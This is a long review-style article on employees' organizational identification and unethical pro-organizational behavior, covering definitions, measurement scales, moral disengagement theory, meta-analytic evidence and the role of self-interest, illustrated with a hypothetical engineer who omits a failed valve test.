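# Organizational overidentification and unethical pro-organizational behavior

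## What identification with an employer is, and what counts as wrongdoing on its behalf

Organizational identification is the degree to which people define themselves by their membership in an organization and feel its successes and failures as their own. Management scholars have written about it since the 1940s and studied it heavily since 1989, mostly as something employers should want. Employees who identify with an organization tend to enjoy their work more and do more than the job requires. But some employees lie to customers or hide defects because they want the organization to do well. Since 2010, a separate line of research has studied this conduct as unethical pro-organizational behavior, or UPB.

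In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a company that makes pressure valves runs the tests that a customer requires before delivery. One valve fails, but she leaves that test out of her report, so the customer sees no failures. On almost any view, she has done wrong. But we can't tell from the report alone whether she did it for the company, or whether her attachment to the company helps explain it. Both depend on what she knew and what she was trying to achieve.

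### Membership as part of the self

The modern concept comes from Ashforth and Mael's *Social Identity Theory and the Organization* (1989). The social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues, who developed social identity theory, argued that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and the value and feeling they attach to belonging. A person's self-esteem then depends partly on how the group is doing, which gives members a motive to see their group as better than its rivals. Ashforth and Mael treated the employer as one such group and defined identification as a "perception of oneness" with it.

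Scholars disagree about what the concept of identification should include. Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008), in *Identification in Organizations*, arranged the competing definitions as a set of rings. At the core, a person thinks of himself as a member, cares about being one and has feelings about it. A wider ring adds the organization's values, goals and beliefs, which members usually but not always adopt. Some researchers also include behavior, but Ashforth and colleagues treat it as a likely result of identification. Their approach is clearly better for studying misconduct, because if identification included acting on the employer's behalf by definition, finding that strongly identified people do so would not be a discovery.

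The standard questionnaire, also by Mael and Ashforth, has six statements. In *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility on Workplace Safety* (2024), employees rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with statements such as "My organization's successes are my successes." They also rated whether they took criticism of the organization as a personal insult. A third statement, which appears in *Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility and Workplace Pro-Environmental Behaviors*, is about whether the person usually says "we" rather than "they" when talking about the organization. Researchers average the answers into one score. They have also adapted the statements to nations, religious groups and store brands. According to *Psychometric Evaluation of the Identification with the Country Scale* (2026), the scores predict extreme acts on a group's behalf better than other prominent measures do.

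Many employees don't react this strongly. In interviews for *Employees' experiences of personal and collective work-identity* (2025), most respondents said they would not take praise of their organization as a personal compliment, but one compared hearing the organization slandered to hearing a family member slandered.

### Satisfaction, commitment and fear of dismissal

Someone can identify with an employer and be unhappy there. Job satisfaction is whether a person likes the work, and commitment, as most researchers use the word, is a favorable attitude toward an organization that remains separate from oneself. A committed employee can transfer that attitude to another employer who earns it. Identification ties a person's standing to one particular organization, so bad news about it hurts them. Ashforth and colleagues cite the Port Authority, whose employees felt anger and frustration when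 the press attacked its reputation as a humane organization. They also cite a 2006 study by Olivier Herrbach, who found that identification was associated with negative emotions at work but commitment was not.

In practice, measures of identification and commitment overlap. One widely used commitment questionnaire includes a statement about feeling the organization's problems as one's own, which would fit just as well in Mael and Ashforth's identification questionnaire. Statistical tests generally distinguish the two, but people who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

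Fear of dismissal is distinct from identification. Gigol (2021), in *Leadership, religiousness, state ownership of an enterprise and unethical pro-organizational behavior*, separates identification from "continuance commitment", employees' awareness of what they would lose by leaving. An engineer with a mortgage and no other job offers may drop the failed test from her report to keep her job, even if she cares nothing for the company's reputation. The customer would receive the same report if she had dropped it out of identification with the company.

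Most of the evidence on these matters consists of correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that express how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such pattern. *Where there is light, there is dark* (Conroy, Henle and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2015 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others to estimate an average effect. In it, identification correlated at 0.41 with desirable attitudes and at 0.29 with desirable behavior. Squaring the second figure gives about 0.08, so differences in identification go with roughly 8 percent of the differences in how well people behave toward their organization. That is respectable for a workplace survey, but it leaves most of the differences unexplained. A correlation also doesn't show which of the two came first.

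### Other loyalties

An employer is only one of the things a worker may identify with. *Individual-level Foci of Identification at Work*, a review of 253 articles published between 2005 and 2016, lists nine, including the leader, the team and the profession. People usually feel closer to a smaller group, such as their team, than to the organization. Looking back on their article after 35 years in *Back to the Future* (2024), Ashforth and Mael wrote that they would now spend less time on the organization and more on other targets, since these "often matter even more." Much of the research relies on surveys that measure only identification with the organization, and these may attribute to that identification what people do for their boss or teammates.

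People can also identify with a cause. Someone who thinks of herself as an environmentalist may join a solar company for that reason, and may work there for years without having to ask whether she is loyal to the company or to the climate. The question comes up when the company increases its sales in a way that harms the climate.

Loyalties to a profession and an employer conflict more often. The textbook example is the lawyer who puts professional standards above her employer's financial interests. Loyalty to a leader can also work against the organization. *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior* deals with subordinates who hide information from the organization because it would damage their direct supervisor. The engineer with the failed valve has several of these loyalties at once, since professional standards call for reporting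 the failure and her team may badly want to ship.

People handle such conflicts by ranking their identities and deferring to the top one, or by keeping them apart in their minds so that they rarely notice the clash. Some suppress one identity altogether, which Ashforth and colleagues call "identicide". Ostermeier, Anzollitto and colleagues (2023), in *When identities collide*, built a measure of conflict between organizational and professional identity. Higher scores went with emotional exhaustion and psychological distress, and through these with a stronger intention to quit. But a person feels the conflict only if both identities matter to her. An engineer who now thinks of herself only as a company employee may leave out the test without feeling troubled.

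### Overidentification

That last condition is close to what Janet Dukerich, Roderick Kramer and Judi McLean Parks described in 1998 as overidentification, meaning identification so strong that the organization's interests crowd out the person's other loyalties and independent judgment. In Conroy and colleagues' account, the person comes to rely almost entirely on membership to meet their needs. Dukerich and her co-authors expected overidentified members to trust one another automatically and see less need to step in when a colleague did something questionable. Such members would also keep doubts to themselves, lose the ability to ask whether the organization was acting ethically, and sometimes act unethically on its behalf.

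Ashforth and colleagues took up the warning in 2008 and added that overidentification is more likely in organizations whose demands are open-ended and keep growing, and in visible, high-status roles that people find rewarding in themselves. They cited a study of Episcopal priests, many of whom worried about overidentification. One priest said, "It is as though there isn't a living, growing person behind the collar."

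Two reviews have since collected these findings. Conroy and colleagues gathered evidence that identification can lead to unethical behavior, resistance to change, lower performance, conflict with other people, negative emotions and reduced well-being. They also found that the outcome depends on circumstances, such as threats to a person's identity, and on the person's morality and other identifications. Caprar, Walker and Ashforth reviewed the negative effects again in 2022. The two titles refer to "high" and "strong" identification, respectively, and neither uses the word "overidentification".

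The choice of words fits the way researchers work, since they generally don't measure overidentification separately but give people the ordinary questionnaire and look at those who score high. Gigol says only that overidentification "may arise" when identification is high. This is a real weakness, because none of the statements quoted above covers what else the person cares about or whether she could still tell her employer that it was wrong. A nurse might agree strongly with all six statements about her hospital and also be the first to report it for neglecting patients. Crowding out is a relation between loyalties, so a proper test would have to measure at least two of them, along with the person's willingness to dissent. The study of the priests came closer to capturing overidentification, because the priests could describe what the role was doing to the rest of their lives. But such interviews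 are hard to turn into a score, and nearly all the statistics on identification and misconduct use the ordinary scale. They show what happens as identification rises, but mostly can't show whether it becomes different in kind beyond some point.

### Wrongdoing for the organization's sake

Umphress and Bingham (2011), in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, define unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) as acts "intended to promote the effective functioning of the organization or its members" that also violate "core societal values, mores, laws, or standards of proper conduct." Bingham's examples, in BYU Marriott School of Management's *Why Employees Do Bad Things for Companies They Love*, are lying to placate customers, selling unsafe products and shredding documents to cover something up. In Umphress and Bingham's theory, employees come to overlook the moral content of what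 they do, which is a form of moral disengagement. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) had published the first field studies of UPB a year earlier, in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*.

To count as UPB, an act must be both unethical by society's standards and intended to help the organization. *The Two-Sided Effect of Leader Unethical Pro-organizational Behaviors on Subordinates' Behaviors* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that breaking the organization's own rules is not enough. If the engineer's company forbids staff to send raw data to customers and she sends the failed result anyway, she has broken a rule but has not committed UPB. Because the second test depends on what she intends, small changes to her story can change whether her act counts.

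An employee who knows that a valve failed its test and leaves the test out of her report so that the company will keep a contract is engaging in unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB). If she copied the wrong column into the report and never noticed, she made an honest error. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Moving Beyond Initiative*, draw the same distinction for a salesperson who sells a defective product, which counts as UPB if he knows about the defect and sells the product to save the company money, but not if he is unaware of the defect. Hiding a test she botched herself, only to protect her bonus, isn't UPB either, because she is acting for herself and any benefit to the company is incidental. If she leaves out the failure because she can't be bothered to write it up, she may be negligent or worse, but she isn't trying to benefit anyone.

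Wang and colleagues classify an act as UPB by its motive, whatever the result. Her omission, made out of loyalty, still counts if the customer discovers it, cancels the contract and sues, costing the company far more than one bad valve would have.

Motives are usually mixed. The engineer may want to save both the contract and her bonus, and *The role of self-interest in unethical pro-organizational behavior* (2024), a meta-analysis, proposes a revised definition that allows for both motives. Researchers also disagree about whether the term should cover acts done under orders. Coşkun and Ülgen (2017), in *Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, follow Umphress and Bingham in limiting it to acts that are neither ordered nor part of a job description. Wang and colleagues think this is too narrow. They argue that many employees do such things unwillingly, under pressure from a boss or for fear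 of missing a target, and they propose to call this "compulsory" UPB and measure it separately. Measuring it separately seems wise, whatever it is called, because we learn little about identification from an engineer who drops the test because her manager pressures her.

Researchers usually measure UPB with a six-item scale that Umphress and colleagues published in 2010. People rate how much they agree that, if it would help the organization, they "would misrepresent the truth to make my organization look good" or "withhold negative information about my company or its products from customers and clients." The second item nearly matches the engineer's case. Other items are less apt. One is about giving an incompetent colleague a good reference so that another employer will hire him, and Wang and colleagues list several studies that dropped it. Two of the six begin "If my organization needed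 me to", which leaves it unclear whether anyone has asked for the act, even though the definition separates volunteered acts from ordered ones.

A bigger limitation is that the scale measures what people say they would be willing to do. Coşkun and Ülgen, who reviewed 28 studies of UPB, criticized both scales then in use for this; 21 of the studies relied on questionnaires and only four ran experiments. People also have a reason to understate their willingness to deceive customers. Resende, Guimarães and Porto (2026), in *Observed Unethical Behavior at Work and Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, tried to reduce this problem by replacing "I" with "other employees" in a survey of 1,219 Brazilian employees. Even then, the average answer was 2.29 on a scale from 1 to 7. Most of the variation researchers have to explain is therefore between people who flatly reject such conduct and people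 who reject it a little less firmly.

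## How identification leads a person to excuse wrongdoing

Most employees say they wouldn't deceive a customer for their employer, so a theory of UPB has to explain how someone who holds that view does it anyway. The engineer with the failed valve presumably thinks that test reports should be true. In the usual account, her attachment to the company leads her to act against that belief in five steps. She adopts the company's interest as her own, feels a threat to the company as a threat to herself, and gives less weight to outsiders' interests. She then comes to see the omission as acceptable and feels little of the guilt that might have stopped her. Researchers have assembled this sequence from several theories and tested some parts of it much better than others.

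### From attachment to a false report

Suppose the engineer has worked at the company for eight years and takes its successes personally. Whether that leads her to excuse wrongdoing depends largely on what she thinks the company's interest is. Resick, one of the researchers, warns in Drexel University's *Employees Act Unethically When They Think It Benefits Employers* (2020) that any benefit from UPB is short-sighted, because the organization risks losing customers, damaging its reputation or ending up in court. If she is thinking about the company's next ten years and not only this contract, she may report the failure out of loyalty.

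Now her manager mentions that the company could lose the contract. Irshad and Bashir (2020), in *The Dark Side of Organizational Identification*, argue that highly identified employees treat a threat to the organization as a threat to their own identity and will do what they can to protect the image they share with it. She could still ask the customer for another week and replace the valve, and if the customer agrees, she has no wrongdoing to excuse. She is more likely to start excusing wrongdoing when every honest option would hurt the company in some way.

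The engineer also has to stop thinking much about the people who will work near the valve. In *For the Sake of the Ingroup*, Chen, Sheldon and colleagues offer an explanation based on collectivism, a value orientation that puts the group first. They argue that collectivist morality depends on who the other person is. It discourages employees from cheating for their own gain but makes them readier to cheat for the group, so an engineer who would never pad her expenses might still shade a test report. Resick similarly describes strongly identified employees as becoming less sensitive to the wider implications of UPB, while those who identify less are more likely to consider information that points to a moral problem. If the engineer has visited the customer's plant and met the operators, she may find them harder to ignore.

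She still knows what a false report is, so to excuse writing one, she has to describe it to herself as something else. Purdue University's *When helping crosses a line*, on Elizabeth Umphress's research, lists softened numbers, selective reporting and "forgetting" to mention bad news as typical cases of UPB, which employees often experience as "being a good teammate". Resick and his colleagues also found that strongly identified employees were more likely to view UPB as ethically appropriate. The engineer might decide that the failed test was a fluke and that including it would only confuse the customer. She would find this harder to believe if a colleague asked why the report covers nine valves when the company made ten.

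Finally, expecting to feel guilty often keeps people from doing wrong. An employee who removes a result from a report expects little guilt if she believes she is only tidying up the data. If she only half believes it, the guilt she expects may be enough to make her put the result back. She may also feel guilty after she has sent the report. Payne (2023), in *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons*, notes that Umphress and Bingham expected guilt and shame after the act to discourage people from repeating it.

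### Neutralization and moral disengagement

Umphress and Bingham proposed a more compact model in 2011. It starts from two factors, identification and a good exchange relationship, in which the employer has treated the employee well and she wants to return the favor. In the model, both lead to UPB only through neutralization, the process by which a person overlooks the moral content of an unethical act. Umphress and Bingham also expected features of the situation and the person to strengthen or weaken these links, and they warned that an amoral company culture could foster such conduct.

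The term "neutralization" describes what people do but not how they do it. To explain how, researchers mostly use the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. Dahl and Waltzer (2018) explain in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct* that, under this theory, people can hold a general principle, such as keeping promises, and still turn it off in a particular case to avoid thinking that they have done something wrong. Bandura listed eight ways of doing this. Payne illustrates them with an employee who misrepresents a product's safety risks to a customer, which is close to the engineer's situation.

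Three of the eight change how the act looks, and these seem to fit loyalty best:

- **Moral justification** appeals to a good cause. Payne's employee reasons that winning new business matters more than being honest about safety. The engineer could tell herself that the contract keeps forty colleagues in work.
- **Euphemistic labeling** gives the act a milder name. The employee isn't lying but "selectively communicating".
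- **Advantageous comparison** sets the act beside something worse. Competitors misstate their risks too, and by more.

Moral justification has the closest tie to identification, because the more someone cares about the company's welfare, the more easily they can see protecting it as a good cause. An employee who doesn't care whether the company survives can't easily excuse a lie by saying that it saved the company.

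Two other mechanisms shift responsibility. In displacement of responsibility, the employee reasons that the boss expects the deception. Loyalty may make this easier, since a devoted employee may trust the boss's judgment, but a frightened employee with no loyalty can use the same excuse. In diffusion of responsibility, the employee reasons that giving customers accurate safety information is other people's job. A person can also distort the consequences by deciding that accidents rarely happen, and Payne adds that he may destroy records that suggest otherwise. The last two mechanisms concern the victim. The employee may dehumanize customers, telling himself they are too ignorant to understand the risks, or blame them for not asking more questions. The engineer probably doesn't need to do either, since she can respect the plant's operators and still put her colleagues first.

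There is little direct evidence that identification makes these excuses more persuasive. Goupal (2021), in *Recognizing Moral Disengagement*, measured how strongly 213 psychology students identified with Apple or Microsoft and had them rate the ethics of scenarios that each showed one of four disengagement tactics. Most of the predicted effects did not appear. Students who identified more strongly found advantageous comparison less acceptable, the opposite of what one would expect if identification made people lenient. However, identification with a computer brand is a weak proxy for the identification an employee develops over years in a job.

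Neutralization is overlooking a moral question and moral disengagement is answering it badly, though researchers often treat them as nearly the same thing. An engineer who tells herself that forty jobs outweigh one test result has noticed the question. Another engineer may have left out so many test results as "flukes" over the years that she no longer notices it. Someone could talk the first engineer out of her argument, but the second would first have to see that leaving out a result needs justifying.

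It also isn't settled whether the excuse comes before or after the act. Bandura and his colleagues wrote that people don't ordinarily do reprehensible things "until they have justified to themselves the rightness of their actions", so the excuse comes first and makes the act possible. Umphress and Bingham also allowed for the reverse, in which someone acts, notices that the act doesn't fit her beliefs, and neutralizes it to relieve the discomfort. If the engineer drops the result in a hurry on Friday and works out over the weekend why this was fine, her excuse didn't cause that omission, though it might make the next one easier. A survey that measures excuses and misconduct on the same day can't show which came first.

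### A debt to the company

In two 2010 field studies, Umphress and colleagues surveyed hundreds of anonymous workers about how strongly they identified with their employer, how willing they were to engage in unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB), and how strongly they believed that people should repay those who treat them well (positive reciprocity beliefs). Answers were highly consistent across the six UPB items, with a reliability of 0.91, where 1 is perfect consistency.

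Researchers predicted that people who identify more with their organization would be more willing to commit unethical pro-organizational behavior, and that this tendency would be stronger in people with strong reciprocity beliefs. BYU Marriott School of Management gives the example of a community activist who works for a manufacturer that prides itself on its social initiatives. The researchers suggested that she might be more likely to cut corners for the company.

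A simple equation shows how the two predictions differ. Let I be a person's identification and R her reciprocity beliefs, both measured from the average:

willingness = a + bI + cR + d(I × R)

One extra point of identification changes willingness by b + dR. So b is the effect of identification on someone with average reciprocity beliefs (R = 0), and d is how much that effect grows with each one-unit increase in R. The researchers expected both to be positive.

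In both studies, identification predicted unethical pro-organizational behavior only in combination with strong reciprocity beliefs. This surprised the researchers, who had expected identification to predict it alone. An employee who believes in her company's mission is noticeably more willing to deceive on its behalf only if she also thinks that the company has been good to her and that she ought to repay it.

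The five-step account does not easily explain this result, because none of its steps involves a debt. If the company's interest had truly become the engineer's own, she would no more need to feel indebted to the company than to herself. The 2011 model fits the finding somewhat better because it includes good treatment by the employer as a second starting point. But the two routes in that model are separate, so identification should still have an effect without good treatment.

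The meaning of the reciprocity beliefs is also open to dispute. Umphress and colleagues suggested that employees who hold them may be anticipating a future reward, and Payne states this as the explanation. But a person can believe in returning kindness without expecting anything further, and the result fits either motive. An engineer might think "they stood by me when I was ill", or she might think "they'll remember this at promotion time", in which case she is acting at least partly for herself.

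Later writers have sometimes omitted this qualification. Payne's introduction, for example, cites the 2010 paper as evidence that highly identified people are more likely to engage in UPB. He quotes its conclusion that identification "alone does not predict unethical behavior" only later in the article.

### Moral disengagement as the middle step

Chen, Chen and Sheldon (2016), in *Relaxing moral reasoning to win*, tested whether identification leads to moral disengagement, which in turn leads to UPB. Researchers test a middle step like this by estimating how much disengagement rises with identification, and how much UPB rises with disengagement among people who identify equally strongly. The product of the two estimates is the indirect effect, the part of the association between identification and UPB that runs through disengagement. If either estimate is close to zero, so is the indirect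 effect, and the explanation fails.

Three studies in China and the United States used surveys and written scenarios. In the first, people who identified more strongly with their organization engaged in more UPB, and moral disengagement accounted for the association. The second repeated this result and found that the indirect effect through moral disengagement was stronger among employees who saw more competition in their industry. The researchers reasoned that when rivals threaten an organization's survival, its members have more at stake and find their justifications more compelling. For the engineer, "we'll go under without this contract" is a better excuse than "we'll miss our target".

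Their third study was a vignette experiment, in which participants read about a situation whose details varied between groups. It reproduced the earlier findings. This is the best evidence for the model, because with random assignment, the readers' personalities can't explain a difference between the groups. But reading a few paragraphs can't give anyone a long attachment to an employer, and people's answers may not match what they would do with a real customer. Researchers would also have to vary disengagement independently to show that it causes UPB, because varying the situation shows only the situation's effects.

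Chen, Chen and Sheldon found a link between identification and UPB, where Umphress and colleagues had found none without reciprocity beliefs. Both findings could be right. If most people in a sample believe strongly in repaying good treatment, identification will seem to predict UPB on its own, because nearly everyone holds the belief that the link depends on. This is only a possible explanation, though, and other studies are hard to reconcile with it.

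### Engineers, accountants and a weak link

Payne's study comes closest to the hypothetical engineer's case. He surveyed 281 American civil engineers with the standard identification questionnaire, the six UPB items and an eight-item measure of moral disengagement. Identification correlated at −0.04 with UPB and −0.10 with disengagement, neither reliably different from zero. But disengagement and UPB correlated at 0.59, which means they share about a third of their variance.

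One would not expect much UPB among these engineers, and their average score was 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 7. Correlations tend to shrink when nearly everyone scores near the bottom, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same scores were still strongly related to disengagement.

In *Not in my Occupation*, Coppins (2019) had 193 accountants make decisions in ethical scenarios. Identification had a slightly negative relationship with UPB, but it was not statistically significant. The indirect effect through moral disengagement was significant but also negative, the opposite of what the model predicted. Other surveys, including Gigol's survey of 389 Polish employees, do find the expected link. The next section discusses the pooled results.

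*How I Speak Defines What I Do* examines employees who identify with a language group rather than an employer, but it finds the same imbalance. In its survey of 309 people, identification predicted moral disengagement only weakly (a coefficient of 0.13), while disengagement predicted UPB much more strongly (0.69). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.09. People who excuse wrongdoing are much more willing to commit it, but how strongly someone identifies with a group is a poor predictor of whether they will excuse it.

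Even the strong half of the chain, from moral disengagement to unethical behavior, may be less informative than it looks. The disengagement questionnaire that Payne used measures a general tendency. One of the statements Wen and colleagues quote from it says that, given how grossly people misrepresent themselves, "it is hardly a sin to inflate your own credentials a bit". Someone who agrees with that will probably also agree that he would misrepresent the truth to make his organization look good. The two answers may both reflect a relaxed attitude to lying, without one leading to the other. *Why employees do bad things* (2012), which introduced a short measure of this tendency, found that it predicted many kinds of unethical behavior at work, in the laboratory and in the field, so the tendency isn't specific to people acting out of loyalty.

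Moral disengagement theory describes how an otherwise honest engineer might, on one particular afternoon, turn off a standard she normally applies. A questionnaire about credentials and rumors would not detect this, because she could disagree with every statement on it and still leave out the test. Payne acknowledges that the idea of disengagement as a process still lacks empirical support.

### Evidence over time and from experiments

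The early steps of the sequence have the least support. The claim that a threat to the employer feels personal is based mostly on social identity theory, along with people's agreement that criticism of their organization feels like an insult. Payne's survey measured everything at one time, and he says it can't support conclusions about causes.

Irshad and Bashir improved on this by leaving time between questionnaires, which makes it less likely that people's answers to one set of questions colored their answers to the next. In their study of 259 hospitality employees, stronger identification was linked to more UPB, though this doesn't prove that identification caused the behavior. The middle step in their study was extra work that employees do because the organization expects it of them, rather than an excuse. Irshad and Bashir argue that people who feel bound to go beyond their job description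 may extend this to unethical acts. An engineer could act this way while knowing that the report is false. If so, some of what looks like disengagement in other studies may be a feeling of having no choice.

The most direct experiments on the role of guilt come from sport. *The effects of moral disengagement mechanisms on doping likelihood* describes a study in which athletes imagined neutral situations and situations that each offered one of six of Bandura's mechanisms. They rated how likely they would be to dope and how guilty they would expect to feel. All six mechanisms raised the likelihood of doping, and all but euphemistic labeling lowered the expected guilt. Since euphemistic labeling did not reduce guilt much, a milder name may work in some other way, perhaps by making the act seem ordinary.

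A second doping study, *A Multistudy Cross-Sectional and Experimental Examination Into the Interactive Effects*, found that situations with more opportunity for moral disengagement made doping more likely, and that lower expected guilt helped explain why. In both doping experiments, the researchers varied the available excuses and measured the effect on intentions, which surveys of employees cannot do. The results support the last two steps reasonably well as general psychology. But athletes who dope stand to benefit personally, and neither experiment shows that loyalty to an employer gives people an excuse for wrongdoing.

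People may also be unable to report their own excuses. Fida and colleagues (2022) developed an indirect measure, based on a task instead of stated agreement, to capture moral disengagement that people may not express openly. When they analyzed it together with an ordinary questionnaire, only the indirect measure was associated with actual misconduct. This is a reason for caution about nearly all the workplace studies, which compare what employees say about their excuses with what they say they would do. The finding also fits the idea that some people overlook the moral question entirely. For example, an engineer who sees nothing wrong with her report would have no excuse to tell a researcher about.

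## How strong the link is, and whether self-interest explains it better

Payne found no link between identification and UPB among American civil engineers, while Gigol found one among Polish employees. Studies of a few hundred people sometimes disagree by chance, so pooling them gives a steadier estimate. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples with 8,861 participants and found an average correlation of 0.188 between identification and UPB. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.125 to 0.251, well above zero. People who identify more strongly with their employer therefore tend to be more willing to act unethically for it, but the tendency is weak.

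### What a correlation of 0.188 means

Squaring the correlation of 0.188 gives 0.035, so identification and UPB share about 3.5 percent of their variance. The ends of the interval give 1.6 and 6.3 percent.

Suppose 200 employees fill in both questionnaires, and we split them at the median on each, so that 100 count as high identifiers and 100 as low. If the scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.188, about 56 of the high identifiers will land in the upper half for UPB, against 44 of the low identifiers. (The share is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.) A common shortcut adds half the correlation to 50 percent and gives 59 and 41. This overstates the gap because it treats 0.188 as the correlation between the high and low labels, when sorting people into halves discards information and shrinks the correlation. On either figure, an employer who tried to spot likely wrongdoers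 by looking for loyal employees would do only a little better than chance.

Even 0.188 is slightly higher than the correlation researchers observe, because Dadaboyev and colleagues corrected it for measurement error. Unreliable questionnaires weaken the observed correlation, so the correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.81 for identification and 0.90 for UPB, which are ordinary for these questionnaires, a corrected 0.188 corresponds to an observed correlation of about 0.16.

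The strength of the link also seems to vary a lot between workplaces. If it were the same everywhere, a sample of 8,861 people would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.02 in either direction, but the actual interval is nearly three times as wide. We can roughly estimate the variation by treating the 31 samples as equal in size and assuming the usual method of pooling. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.032, and multiplying that by the square root of 31 gives a standard deviation of about 0.18 between samples, of which chance explains only a small part. The true correlation could then be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.5, depending on the workplace. Payne's −0.04 and Coppins's slightly negative result for accountants seem consistent with that range.

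Dadaboyev and colleagues found that the link was stronger among men, which might explain some of the variation. The evidence for this is thin, since the interval for the estimate starts at 0.000. Meta-analyses also usually test for such a difference by comparing samples with more men to samples with fewer, and mostly male samples may come from different industries. Age and length of service made no significant difference, so the link apparently doesn't grow stronger over a long career.

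Larger meta-analyses also find a positive link. One that covers 67 samples and 20,957 people found that UPB rises with identification, moral disengagement and job satisfaction. The largest, *A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour* (2026), covers 410 studies and 140,808 people. It divides the influences on UPB into those that attract employees to the organization and those that put them under stress, and finds that both are associated with more UPB. Identification better explained the effect of attraction, while moral disengagement better explained the effect of stress.

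That result doesn't fit well with the model in which identification leads to UPB through disengagement. Perhaps there are two fairly separate routes to UPB. An engineer who loves the company and one who is terrified of missing a target may both leave out the failed valve test, but it may be mainly the frightened engineer who needs an excuse for doing so.

### Doing it for the company or for oneself

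If identification is associated with 3.5 percent of the variation in UPB, something else must account for most of the rest. One candidate is self-interest.

Most researchers have favored the prosocial account, in which people commit UPB mainly to benefit an employer that they identify with and that has treated them well. On the self-interest account, they do it mainly for themselves. An engineer who hides a failed test may save the company a contract, but she also keeps her place on the project and her manager's good opinion. Selfish employees should commit less UPB if the prosocial account is right, and more if the self-interest account is right.

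In *The role of self-interest in unethical pro-organizational behavior*, Steele, Rees and Berry used pooled data to test eight predictions from the prosocial account and eight from the self-interest account. Two of the prosocial predictions held, compared with seven of the self-interest predictions. Measures on the prosocial side had an average correlation of 0.09 with UPB, which corresponds to less than 1 percent of the variance in UPB. Measures on the self-interest side had an average correlation of 0.33, which corresponds to about 11 percent. These averages ignore plus and minus signs, so even correlations in the wrong direction raised them, and 0.09 if anything overstates the support for the prosocial account.

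The comparison depends on which measures represent each motive. Identification and a good exchange relationship with the employer count as prosocial because the prosocial explanation starts from them. For self-interest, researchers often use dispositions such as Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own gain. This division is sensible, but it has at least three problems.

The prosocial measures may not be very distinct from one another. Oliveira, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *Are “Different” Employee–Organizational Bonds All That Different?*, drew on more than 1,400 studies of people's bonds with their employers. They found that identification, emotional commitment, perceived support from the employer and embeddedness in the job correlate strongly with one another, and relate to other things in much the same way. If several of these count as separate tests, the prosocial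 account can fail several times for what is really one failure. (Selfish dispositions may overlap too, in which case the seven successes are also worth less than seven.)

Identification is also partly selfish, since people who protect their company's reputation protect their own standing too. So a strong correlation between identification and UPB wouldn't have proved that people act out of generosity.

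The most serious problem is that the questionnaires overlap in content. Someone who admits to manipulating other people has already admitted to much of what the UPB questionnaire asks about. Measures of attachment are at a disadvantage because statements such as "My organization's successes are my successes" involve no deception. This could account for a good part of the gap between 0.09 and 0.33. A fairer test would use a selfish disposition whose questionnaire doesn't mention lying.

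### Entitled employees

Psychological entitlement comes close to meeting that requirement. It is a fairly stable belief that one should receive good treatment whether or not one deserves it, and the standard questionnaire includes statements such as "I honestly feel I'm just more deserving than others". Lee, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) examined entitlement in two studies, reported in *Investigating When and Why Psychological Entitlement Predicts Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*.

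In Lee and colleagues' first study, 252 employees of a Chinese textile manufacturer answered two questionnaires two weeks apart. Willingness to commit UPB had a correlation of 0.74 with entitlement and 0.28 with identification. When the researchers analyzed all their measures together, entitlement was still significantly associated with UPB, but identification was not.

Identification did make a difference in combination with entitlement. Among employees who identified strongly with the company, willingness to deceive for it rose by 0.63 for each unit of entitlement, compared with 0.33 among those who identified weakly. Even among employees with little attachment to the company, then, the more entitled were readier to deceive for it, which is hard to explain as generosity. Attachment seems to have given entitled employees more reason to help the company, because someone who wants admiration,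 and whose standing depends on the company's, has more to gain when the company looks good.

Similarly, the 2010 field studies by Umphress and colleagues found that identification predicted UPB only in combination with strong reciprocity beliefs. In both cases, identification did little alone but amplified another belief. The two beliefs are nearly opposite, since employees with strong reciprocity beliefs think they owe the company something, while entitled employees think the company owes them.

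The second study, of 230 working adults in the United Kingdom, weakens the case somewhat. The correlation between entitlement and UPB fell to 0.26, and Lee and colleagues say the reason isn't apparent. Identification no longer strengthened the direct link between the two. It may have strengthened the link between moral disengagement and UPB, but that result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The claim that loyalty amplifies entitlement therefore depends heavily on data from one Chinese company.

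The British data do support the self-interest account in other ways. Entitled people were more eager for status, and people eager for status were more willing to commit UPB. Multiplying the two coefficients (0.42 and 0.28) gives an indirect effect of about 0.12. The indirect effect through moral disengagement was about as large, and after accounting for both, entitlement had no reliable remaining effect on UPB. Eagerness for status did not predict acts that harm the employer, such as deliberately working slowly. This makes sense if people commit UPB to look like high performers, because sabotage would make them look like poor ones.

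Lee and colleagues also asked whether participants thought their employer treated them fairly. If UPB is a way of repaying good treatment, people who feel fairly treated should be more willing to commit it. They weren't (the coefficient was 0.01).

### When the employee gains too

In real cases, loyalty and self-interest are often both plausible motives for the same act. Lee and colleagues describe the scandal at Siemens, the German engineering company, which paid €2.5 billion in fines because employees had used bribes to win large contracts. The chief executive, the chairman and all but one of the managing board members lost their jobs. An Italian Siemens manager defended the bribes by saying that the alternative was to turn down the project and lose both the business and "a foot in the door in the Italian market". He mentioned only the company's interests, but a manager who wins a large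 contract usually benefits personally, and loyalty is a more flattering reason to give than ambition.

Researchers can at least ask about the two motives separately. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A contingency perspective of pro-organizational motives, unethical pro-organizational behavior, and organizational citizenship*, did this with 218 salespeople at an internet company in Chengdu, China. The salespeople responded to one set of statements about concern for the employer ("Because I care what happens to the company") and another about wanting to make a good impression ("Because I fear appearing irresponsible"). A month later, they answered the UPB questionnaire.

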